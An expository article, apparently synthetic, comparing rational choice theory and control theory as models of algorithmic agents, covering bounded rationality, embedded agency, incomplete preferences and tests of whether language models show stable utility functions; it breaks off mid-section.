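# Models of adaptive, bounded-rational algorithmic agents: rational choice, control theory and the frameworks between them

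## What do rational choice theory and control theory say an agent is?

An algorithmic agent is a program that receives observations and produces actions, and that people can usefully describe as pursuing a goal. Examples include chess engines, trading programs, software that steers warehouse robots and systems that set prices in online shops. Most analyses of such programs start from one of two older mathematical theories. Rational choice theory, which developed in economics and philosophy, models an agent as choosing the option that ranks highest by its beliefs and preferences. Control theory, which developed in engineering, studies systems that use feedback to keep some quantity near a target or to minimise a given objective function.

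In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian define an agent as a function from everything it has perceived so far to an action. The environment has a state, the agent perceives that state through a filter that may hide part of it, and the action helps to determine the next state. They deliberately leave open whether anything inside the agent thinks. The rule that turns observations into actions is usually called a policy, and rational choice theory and control theory differ over where a policy comes from.

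### The agent as a chooser

Rational choice theory starts from preferences. The objects of preference are lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each, because an agent can seldom be sure what its action will bring about. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set down conditions on such preferences, which textbooks usually state as four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
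- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still prefers A to B after someone mixes the same chance of a third lottery into both.

They proved that an agent whose preferences obey all four ranks lotteries as if it had attached a number $u(x)$, a utility, to every outcome and then taken the probability-weighted average:

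$$U(L) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

This average is the expected utility of the lottery. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to assign the utilities. Someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer them either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the offers seem equally good to them. If that happens when the chance is 3/4, and we set Amsterdam's utility to 0 and Cardiff's to 1, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as with degrees on a thermometer, so only the relative distances between utilities are meaningful.

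The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". An agent that prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with, minus the money. Completeness is harder to defend, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* treats it as a mathematical convenience more than a principle of reason. The theorem also doesn't specify a mechanism, so an agent can satisfy its axioms without storing a utility function.

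Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known. Leonard Savage extended the theory in 1954 to an agent's own degrees of belief, and for these the standard rule of learning is Bayesian updating. The agent gives each hypothesis $h$ a prior probability, and on seeing data $d$ it computes

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

so that a hypothesis gains to the extent that it made the data likely.

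Most interesting agents make many choices, and each choice changes the situation in which they make the next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability for each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that matters for predicting the future. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, gives inventory management as a typical case. If the agent cannot see the whole state, the process is partially observable. The agent then assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities using Bayes's rule, and chooses its actions based on them.

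### The agent as a feedback loop

A controller, as Åström and Murray (2006) describe it, senses what a system is doing, compares that with the desired behaviour, computes a correction and applies it. When a thermostat controls a room's heating, the state is whatever determines how the room will behave next, chiefly the temperatures of the room and its radiators. The output is the sensor reading, the input is the heat the controller supplies, and the set point is the temperature someone has chosen. An open window is a disturbance. Feedback means that the output affects the next input. A heater on a timer that runs for an hour whatever the temperature has no feedback, so engineers call it open-loop.

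Feedback can do harm if the controller ignores delays. Radiators stay hot after the boiler stops, so a bad thermostat lets the room overshoot the set point in both directions. A good one switches the boiler off slightly before the room reaches the set point. Engineers therefore first want a feedback loop to be stable, which for Åström and Murray means that bounded disturbances produce bounded errors. If several control rules are stable, the engineer can write down a cost function, such as the squared error plus a penalty for fuel use, and look for the rule that minimises its total over time.

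This notion of an agent requires very little. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) compares how different fields would model a slime mould that finds the shortest path to food through a maze. A control theorist needs only set points and negative feedback to treat the mould as an agent, while a cognitive scientist may not call it one because it has no apparent memory or representation of a goal. In Hallgren's view, calling something an agent is a choice of model, which should be judged by how well it predicts.

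### One shop, modelled twice

Suppose a program sets the price of one product every morning. At a price of $p$ euros, customers buy $100 - 5p$ units a day, and each unit costs the shop €4.

The first version of the program maximises expected profit. Profit is $(p-4)(100-5p)$, which peaks at a price of €12, where the shop sells 40 units and earns €320 a day. Now suppose demand may have risen to $120 - 5p$. The program cannot see this directly, so it holds a probability $\pi$ that demand is high, and the best price is $12 + 2\pi$. With $\pi$ at 10% it charges €12.20. If the day's sales are nine times as likely under high demand as under normal demand, Bayes's rule raises $\pi$ to 50% and the price goes to €13. A second such day raises them to 90% and €13.80. The price rises towards €14, where the shop sells 50 units and earns €500 a day.

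The second version is a feedback loop. A supplier delivers 40 units every day regardless, the owner wants 200 in stock, and the rule is

$$p = 12 - 0.1\,(\text{stock} - 200)$$

so that every ten missing units add a euro to the price. Here the stock is both state and output, the price is the input, and 200 is the set point. A change in demand is a disturbance. The program contains no demand curve and no wholesale price. When demand rises, the shop sells 60 units on the first day and stock drops to 180. The price goes to €14 the next morning, then to €15 and €15.50, and settles at €16 with 160 units on the shelf.

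Stock never gets back to 200 because a correction proportional to the error does not by itself force the error to zero, as the summary in FBSwiki's *Introduction* explains. Adding a term for the accumulated error ("integral action") would bring stock back to 200, with the price still at €16. Reacting too strongly is worse than reacting too weakly. If the rule uses 0.5 instead of 0.1, the price on successive days is €12, €22, €7 and then €29.50, at which nobody buys anything. In this shop, the loop is stable only if this number, called the gain, is below 0.4.

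When demand rises, the maximiser charges €14 and the loop charges €16. The difference is clearer when demand stays normal and the wholesale cost rises from €4 to €6: the maximiser raises its price from €12 to €13, and the loop keeps its price the same. But much of this difference comes from the conditions I set for each program. If the maximiser also received fixed deliveries of 40 units, its best long-run price would be €12 before the rise in demand and €16 after it. The wholesale cost would no longer affect its price, because it would pay for the 40 units whatever it charged. Someone who saw only the long-run prices could not then tell which program the shop was running.

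### One equation, different givens

The overlap goes deeper than a coincidence of prices. An agent in a Markov decision process has to weigh today's reward against the position in which today's action leaves it. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most it can expect to earn from state $s$ onwards. Then

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big\}$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. This is the Bellman equation. Optimal control, the part of control theory that minimises a cost, uses the same equation with costs in place of rewards and a minimum in place of the maximum.

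The shop's feedback rule drops out of it. Write $e$ for the stock minus 200 and $v$ for the price minus 12. At normal demand tomorrow's error is $e + 5v$. Suppose the owner wants to minimise the sum, over all days to come, of $e^2 + 50v^2$, which penalises both stock errors and price swings. The Bellman equation becomes

$$J(e) = \min_v \{ e^2 + 50v^2 + J(e + 5v) \}$$

and its solution is $J(e) = 2e^2$, with the minimum at $v = -0.1e$. That is exactly the loop above, which now turns out to be a maximiser too, of a peculiar utility. The solution also certifies that the loop is stable, because $2e^2$ shrinks every day until the error is gone. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, show that the same holds for linear systems with quadratic costs in general. Inventory theorists were onto the connection early. *Application of Discrete Variable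 Servo Theory to Inventory Control*, from 1955, derives from feedback theory a reorder rule that minimises the variance of stock, and the "obvious" rule it arrives at was one that some businesses already followed.

Because the two fields share an equation, many of their different terms mean the same thing. *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017) includes a short dictionary that translates the reinforcement learning terms "agent", "environment" and "reward" into the control terms "controller", "system" and (negative) "cost". Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn policies from rewards. In a passage quoted in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto count all work on optimal control as, in a sense, work on reinforcement learning. They admit that this feels "a little unnatural", since most conventional control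 methods require complete knowledge of the system.

That reservation points to the main difference between the two sides, which is what each takes as given. An engineer chooses the number 50 in the shop's cost function to express how much price swings matter, then computes the rule. An economist studying the shop from outside sees the prices and tries to infer the 50. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls these a "control culture", in which the objective is known and the researcher looks for a policy, and an "inference culture", in which the researcher has to recover the objective. Vernade and colleagues add a difference in priorities. Control engineers have historically put stability ahead of optimality because they had seen many designs that were optimal on paper become unstable when the real system departed slightly from the model.

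### Predicting, prescribing and guaranteeing

Whether either model is good depends on what it is used for. A rival shop wants to predict tomorrow's price, the owner wants to know what the price should be, and the warehouse manager wants to be sure that stock will stay within limits whatever customers do.

Economists use expected utility for the first two jobs, prediction and prescription, and it can succeed at one and fail at the other. It may predict the behaviour of a program that contains no utility function, and it may prescribe a calculation that no program could finish. Control theory is best suited to the third job, guaranteeing how a system will behave. Suppose demand can vary from day to day anywhere between $80 - 5p$ and $120 - 5p$. The loop with a gain of 0.1, started at 200, then keeps stock between 160 and 240 forever. The proof uses no probabilities, only the limits on demand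 and its slope. It doesn't guarantee anything about profit, and after the rise in demand the loop earns €480 a day, while the freely ordering maximiser would earn €500.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on bounded rationality divides the field a little differently, into descriptive theories, prescriptive theories and normative standards for judging decisions. It has no separate category for guarantees, though they deserve one when software acts without supervision.

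### Agents that learn and agents with limits

Both pricing programs follow rules fixed in advance. The maximiser changes its price as its beliefs change, but the formula $12 + 2\pi$ and the two candidate demand curves stay the same. An adaptive agent changes its policy with experience while it is acting. A loop that retuned its own gain as it estimated how strongly customers react to price would be adaptive (engineers call this adaptive control). The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because if a policy can take the whole history as input, as in Russell and Subramanian's definition, any deterministic learning program is a single fixed function. Learning changes the shorter rule that maps the present situation to an action.

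Many programs that learned at some point are not adaptive in this sense. AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol with its parameters frozen. Rawat contrasts such cases with a hotel pricing system that kept revising its estimates from realised returns while in use.

The other complication is that agents have limited information, time, memory and computation. A shop with a thousand products and ten possible prices for each has $10^{1000}$ possible price lists, too many for any machine to compare. Bounded rationality means good decision-making, judged relative to these limits. Classical expected utility theory doesn't account for them, because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs (logical omniscience). The usual Bayesian treatment of learning also assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment (realizability).

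Herbert Simon, who had worked in both traditions, raised the problem in 1955. *On the Application of Servomechanism Theory in the Study of Production Control* (Simon, 1952) had applied the theory of self-correcting machines to factory production, and Simon and Holt (1954) had surveyed both feedback and optimisation methods for inventory and production. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) criticises the economists' "economic man", who has clear knowledge, stable preferences and unlimited skill in calculation. Simon wanted to replace him with an organism that has only the information and computing power that real organisms have, and he pointed out that some of the constraints on a choice lie within the chooser.

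His alternative is now called satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. The level rises if good options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find. Simon tried such a procedure on two chess positions where sixteen further moves allow about $10^{24}$ variations, and needed to examine fewer than 100. His other example is a person selling a house, who must accept or refuse each day's offers before seeing the next day's. The optimal lowest acceptable price for today equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting, and computing it requires the probability distribution of offers on every later day. Simon's seller doesn't have these distributions. He starts with a high acceptable price and adjusts it up or down in response to the offers until one meets it. This is a kind of feedback loop with a movable set point.

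Russell and Subramanian, writing forty years later, granted that satisficing was useful for describing how various real decision-makers behave, but objected that it had produced no general prescriptive theory. One could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but the rest of the agent's design stayed fixed.

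## Why does rational choice theory break down for an agent that must compute and learn?

Some of rational choice theory's failures shrink as machines get faster and better informed, but others stay the same size, and at least one gets worse. Simon objected that no real organism could do the calculations the theory requires of economic man. A defender could reply that expected utility is an ideal, like the frictionless plane in physics, and that agents approach it as they improve, but this reply accounts only for the failures that shrink.

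### A bet on a digit of pi

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) offer an agent two options. One pays the value of the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of $\pi$, which is either 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Known methods would need more than $10^{100}$ steps to find the digit, so no computer anyone could build would finish. Since the digits look random, a sensible person treats the bet as a coin toss worth 0.5 and takes the 0.6.

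Expected utility theory doesn't justify that reasoning. The digit follows from the definition of $\pi$, so a logically omniscient agent assigns "the digit is 1" a probability of either 0 or 1, and values the bet at 0 or 1, not 0.5. The only advice we can get from the theory is to compute the digit and then choose.

An obvious fix is to treat computing as another action the agent can pay for. Suppose the agent faces many such bets on different remote digits, half of which are 1. If it could compute them all, it would average $(1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8$ per bet, against 0.6 for always taking the sure payment, so it should pay up to 0.2 to learn a digit. This is sensible, but it assigns a probability of ½ to a mathematical fact. A logically omniscient agent can't do that, because it already knows every digit and would gain nothing by computing them.

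If we drop omniscience and let the agent keep its probability of ½ for the digit, we lose one of the main arguments for using probabilities at all. Bayesians often defend the laws of probability by showing that an agent whose degrees of belief break them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. Suppose the agent gives 0.5 to the digit being 1, and 0.7 to a complicated formula that, unknown to it, is true exactly when the digit is 1. Someone who has proved the equivalence can sell it a ticket on the formula for 0.7, buy a ticket on the digit from it for 0.5, and gain 0.2 whatever the digit is. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent can rule out every Dutch book only if it knows all the consequences of its beliefs. It adds that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with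 a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. If an agent starts from an inconsistent assignment and updates on each theorem it proves, its beliefs may swing wildly instead of settling.

A faster machine would have the same problem with later digits. Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory can tell an agent the best way to use a fixed amount of computing time on every possible problem. They require only that the agent learn to bet well over a long series of problems.

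### Planning and updating take too long

Ordinary planning runs into the same trouble. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. These problems make up the class P. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a machine can check in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though most researchers assume they do.

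An agent that can see the whole state of a Markov decision process can solve the Bellman equation in polynomial time if the states are listed in a table. If it sees only part of the state, its plan has to specify an action after every possible sequence of observations. By the recursion in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015), adding a step to the plan can turn $N$ candidate plans into $U N^Y$, where $U$ is the number of actions and $Y$ the number of possible observations. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 2 plans for one step, 8 for two steps, 128 for three and $2^{63}$ for six. Algorithms can often discard most of them, but some problems reach the worst-case growth, and exact planning of this kind is PSPACE-complete.

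Finding a policy that is merely "good enough" can also be intractable. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, proved that, unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a fixed fraction of the best one for every such problem. Bayesian updating is also hard. Programs usually store a large set of beliefs as a network that records which variables depend directly on which. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) cites proofs that computing a probability from such a network is NP-hard, and that even approximating it crudely can be NP-hard.

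Those results rule out efficient algorithms only if P does not equal PSPACE, but others depend on no conjecture. A shop with a thousand products, each in or out of stock, has $2^{1000}$ states. That is too many to list in a table, so the programmer writes compact rules for how each product's stock changes. For problems in this compressed form, Lusena and colleagues show that even near-optimal planning is EXP-hard, although the agent sees everything. EXP-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), if an agent can observe nothing and its plan can be any length, no algorithm can always decide whether a good enough plan exists. Even with finitely many states, there are infinitely many probability distributions over them, and the search may never end.

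The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026 made it more important to know which assumptions each hardness claim rests on. Many finer claims, about exactly how much time a problem needs, relied on this hypothesis. It says that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each, needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm and a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that claims derived from the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true, and that the algorithm gives no new results for problems such as the travelling salesman problem.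 P versus NP is still open, and the hardness results above never used the hypothesis. Planning software won't get faster either, because OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, as Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. That includes every input that fits in any computer.

Hardness results describe the worst case, and Lusena and colleagues stress that fast algorithms will often do well. Much of a problem's difficulty depends on its structure. The shop that has $10^{1000}$ possible price lists needs only 10,000 calculations if the profit on each product depends on that product's price alone. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) reports a theorem by the economist Modibo Camara that maximising expected utility is intractable unless the utility function has a strong separability property. An agent with limited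 computing power therefore needs either preferences with this property or approximations.

Of the theory's failures, better machines reduce this one most. The theory can still serve as a benchmark, since a theorist can use an ideal to understand simpler programs without running the ideal itself. But the benchmark is of little use to the agent, which usually cannot measure which of two shortcuts performs better while it is making a decision, though a designer with a simulator sometimes can.

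### An offer that pays only if the agent refuses it

Even unlimited computing speed does not help with a problem that Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An agent chooses between $a_0$, which is always worth 0.5, and $a_1$, which is worth 1 if the agent's own program picks $a_0$ when run on this same problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the program is deterministic, knows everything that follows from its own code and always picks the option worth more.

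- If it picks $a_0$, then $a_1$ is worth 1. It knows this, so it picks $a_1$.
- If it picks $a_1$, then $a_1$ is worth 0. It knows this, so it picks $a_0$.

Each assumption leads to a contradiction, so no such agent can exist. A simpler program avoids this problem. It learns from experience that it never gets a reward for taking $a_1$, so it sticks to $a_0$.

A game theorist would suggest randomising. Let the agent pick $a_0$ with probability $q$, and let the prediction come from a separate run with fresh random numbers. Then $a_1$ pays $q$ on average, and the agent earns

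$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + (1-q)\,q$$

This peaks at $q = 3/4$, where the agent earns 0.5625. But there $a_1$ is worth 0.75 and $a_0$ only 0.5, so an agent that compares the two options will stop randomising and take $a_1$, after which $a_1$ is worth nothing. The two options are equally good only at $q = 1/2$, where the agent earns 0.5. Randomising removes the contradiction, but an agent that could commit to $q = 3/4$ would do better than one that maximises at the moment of choice. If the predictor can also copy the program's random numbers, the program is in effect deterministic again and the contradiction returns.

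Oesterheld and colleagues admit that the offer is extreme and unrealistic. They chose it because it isolates a feature of every strategic game, namely that someone in the agent's environment is working out what the agent will do.

Self-knowledge can mislead an agent even when nobody is predicting it. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 gives zero probability to taking the $10, so its expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 is 0/0. They also give an example that uses logic instead of probability. A program looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get $x$, and if I take the $10 I get $y$". If it finds one with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

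Suppose the statement "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0" had a proof. The program would find the proof and take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic any "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the program's logic is strong enough to establish that. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and the program takes the $5. A faster machine does worse here, because a program with too little time to find the proof would have taken the $10.

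### A world larger than the agent

The program in the $5 problem is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of its environment and smaller than the whole. Demski and Garrabrant contrast such an agent with someone playing a video game, who stands outside the game and could in principle hold all of it in mind. An embedded agent can't do that because a complete model of its world would include a complete model of itself, which would take up the whole agent. The true environment therefore isn't among its hypotheses, so realizability fails.

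The pricing program from before can go wrong because it considers only two demand curves, $100 - 5p$ and $120 - 5p$. Suppose the truth is $110 - 5p$, with symmetric random noise on each day's sales. Both hypotheses are then wrong by the same amount, so each day's sales are as likely to favour one as the other. The logarithm of the odds between them follows a random walk, which makes larger and larger swings in both directions. The program therefore spends most days almost certain of one false curve or the other, and it keeps switching between them forever. It charges close to €12 or close to €14, when the best price is €13. The mistake costs only about €5 a day, because profit is flat near its peak. But an owner who signed a long supply contract because the program was 99% certain could lose far more.

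Bayesian learning keeps one guarantee without realizability. Suppose we penalise a forecaster each day by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A Bayesian's total penalty never exceeds that of a hypothesis $h$ in its set by more than $\log(1/P(h))$, where $P(h)$ is the prior probability of $h$. If the shop's program started with 10% on high demand, its total penalty will never exceed that of the high-demand curve by more than 2.3, however long it runs. This guarantee only compares the agent's predictions with those of its own hypotheses, which may all be poor. Demski and Garrabrant point out that without realizability, an agent's beliefs may oscillate, its probabilities may not match frequencies, and its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes may all be wrong.

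One response is to include more hypotheses. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It predicts nearly as well as any computable rival. But the proofs that its actions are good still assume realizability, and AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it doesn't belong to the class of environments it considers. It avoids the problem by having more computing power than any environment it might face. Real agents can't do this, even with extra hardware, when that hardware is also part of the world and rivals are buying it too.

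The assumption has also shaped how researchers think about learning. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that every Markov decision process has an optimal fixed policy, which encourages people to design agents that find a solution and then stop learning. An agent that can't represent the solution may have to keep adapting.

### Preferences with gaps

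So far we have assumed that the agent knows what it wants. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenge this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They give the example of a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and yet not be indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra €100 on one side would make her prefer that side, but it doesn't. They call this a preferential gap, and it violates the completeness axiom. They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values as decisions come up, so a fixed ranking of all outcomes leaves out the process that produced it.

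Gaps in an agent's preferences can have mundane causes as well as deep conflicts of value. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists lack of time and the need for too much computation among them. A pricing program, for example, has a gap between two price lists if it has never had the time or computing power to compare them. If an observer makes the agent choose anyway, it may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that if a machine forces a person to choose between incomparable options, she will look irrational to the machine even if she has made no mistake.

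Completeness is one of several conditions that a goal must meet before a programmer can express it as a reward. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. Their theorem is that the ordering satisfies five axioms if and only if there is a utility $u$ that represents it, a reward $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 such that

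$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t$ is a single step, one observation and one action, and $t \cdot h$ is that step followed by the history $h$. Four of the axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The new one requires that putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by $\gamma(t)$. The step may weaken the preference or cancel it, but it can't reverse it.

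Many reasonable goals fail this test. Suppose a shop owner wants to keep her promises. She prefers to give a discount today if she promised one yesterday, and to charge full price otherwise. Yesterday's promise reverses her ranking of today's actions, so no reward that depends only on the latest step can express her goal. A programmer can fix this for a program with the same goal by adding outstanding promises to what the program observes.

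Limits on averages cause a different problem, because they can make an agent's preferences violate independence. Suppose the owner wants to maximize expected profit while keeping expected late deliveries to at most ten a day. Plan A earns €300 with 10 late deliveries, and plan B earns €400 with 15, so she chooses A. Suppose each plan is then mixed half and half with plan C, which earns €100 with no late deliveries. The mixture with A earns €200 with 5 late, and the mixture with B earns €250 with 7.5 late. Both mixtures are within the limit, so she prefers the one with B, even though she chose A over B. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such goals can also violate continuity.

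A goal that satisfies only the first four axioms can still be expressed as a reward, by making the reward for each step the change in the utility of the whole history up to that point. But computing this reward may require perfect memory of everything that has happened, which a bounded agent doesn't have. So whether such an agent can use the reward often depends on whether the goal also satisfies the fifth axiom.

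### Does incoherence cost money?

Defenders of expected utility reply that an agent which breaks the axioms is open to exploitation. The best-known example is the money pump against cyclic preferences, and Johan Gustafsson gives a similar argument for completeness, from which he goes on to defend the other axioms. Suppose an agent owns a seaside flat with parking. It prefers this to the same flat without parking, but doesn't rank a city flat as better than, worse than or equal to either one. A trader offers the city flat in exchange for the seaside flat with parking, then offers the seaside flat without parking in exchange for the city flat. The agent's preferences don't rule out either swap. If it accepts both, it ends up with a flat it considers worse than the one it started with.

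The argument is weaker than the original money pump because these preferences permit the loss but don't compel it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report Elliott Thornley's reply, which Petersen has formalised, that the agent can follow a rule of never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the flat with parking for the city flat, the agent refuses the flat without parking and keeps the city flat, which is not worse than the one it started with. Money pumps are therefore an argument against cyclic preferences, but agents with incomplete preferences can avoid the loss as long as they remember what they have refused.

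However, because this rule relies on memory, an agent that uses it can make different choices in identical situations, depending on how it got there, so it can't plan with the Bellman equation in its usual form. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) shows that a wider family of agents that violate expected utility can coordinate their successive choices, avoid money pumps and still plan tractably. Dropping completeness also makes other axioms harder to keep. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that an agent with incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options can't satisfy both independence and the plausible principle that someone who prefers one lottery to another should prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one of the second.

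It's also unclear how often real agents meet anyone who can exploit their inconsistent preferences to cause them a sure loss. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is sceptical of the argument, sometimes made by AI researchers, that training or competition will weed out agents that suffer such losses and leave only expected utility maximisers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also take Camara's work to mean that, for many utility functions, an agent with limited computation must choose between obeying the axioms perfectly and getting close to what it originally wanted.

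### Does every agent maximise something?

A different objection is that the theory can't fail, because it rules out no behaviour. Anything, even a rock, maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the exact sequence of actions it performed and 0 to every other sequence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that any complete and transitive preferences over a countable set of histories have a utility function. If utility can depend on the whole history, the victim of the money pump has one too, since we can describe it as an agent that values swapping.

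This objection also undermines the money-pump defence. If utility may depend on anything, no agent is incoherent, so there is no incoherence for a money pump to exploit. Restricting utility to what the agent finally owns means that a pumped agent really has lost something, but it also turns the theory into a claim about behaviour that could be false.

Theorists put content back into the model by restricting what utility may depend on. Tarsney defines utility over final outcomes only. Such an agent ranks its future prospects in a fixed order, whatever it did earlier and whatever else is on offer. The flat owner who remembers refused offers doesn't behave like this, so observers could distinguish that owner from such an agent. Tarsney derives from this assumption and very little else that power is useful for most possible goals. He also proves that it's often impossible to rank an agent's options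 by how much power they give, and in those cases a forecaster needs to know the agent's actual goals. Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom is also a restriction, and the shop owner who keeps her promises is a counterexample to it unless her promises are part of what the program observes.

How much empirical content the theory regains depends on what else the observer knows. Someone who sees a pricing program leave its price unchanged after the wholesale cost rises can't tell whether the program is maximising profit without knowing whether its deliveries are fixed. Researchers who test language models for a stable utility function must similarly decide in advance which outcomes count and which differences between situations shouldn't matter.

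## Do today's AI systems choose as if they had a stable utility function?

Developers train a large language model to predict the next piece of text, then train it further on human ratings and scored tasks. They don't write a utility function into it, so any preferences it has are a by-product of training. The model can still make choices when asked, so researchers can give it the tests that economists devised for consumers. Recent models mostly pass when the questions are all of one kind, but their rankings often change with the wording or order of the options. In a large 2026 experiment, offering models an outcome they ranked highly did not improve the quality of their work.

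### Two shopping trips

The classic test is based on purchases, not stated preferences. Suppose a program has €10 to spend on coffee and tea. On Monday coffee costs €1 a packet and tea €2, and it buys 2 coffees and 4 teas. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys 4 coffees and 2 teas. Tuesday's basket would have cost only €8 on Monday, so Monday's purchase reveals a preference for Monday's basket. But Monday's basket would also have cost only €8 on Tuesday, so Tuesday's purchase reveals the opposite preference. No utility function that rises with both goods fits both purchases.

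The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions. If a chain of purchases reveals basket $x$ to be at least as good as basket $y$, then $x$ must have cost at least as much as $y$ on the day the buyer bought $y$. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases obeys GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function would produce it. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if a model passes, no further test of the same data can show that it is irrational.

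GARP is pass or fail, so economists also use an efficiency index to measure how bad a failure is. They count a basket as turned down only if it cost no more than a fraction $e$ of the budget, and look for the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8. If the program had bought 4 coffees and 3 teas on Monday, and 3 coffees and 4 teas on Tuesday, the other day's basket would have been over budget each time, at €11. There would be no contradiction, and the index would be 1.

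*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applied this test to GPT-3.5, with 25 budget decisions in each of four domains: risk, time, sharing with others and food. The average index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than for people in comparable experiments. That model is long obsolete, and the test was easy. As Andrews notes, it used two goods and fairly few budgets, which leaves little room for contradictions. A program that always spends half its money on each good, with no interest in either, gets a perfect score at any prices because it behaves exactly like a maximiser of the product of the two quantities.

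### Fitting a utility to thousands of answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested choices beyond groceries in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as choosing each option half the time.

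They then fitted a utility to the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome's utility is a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divide the gap between the means by the spread of the two draws combined:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

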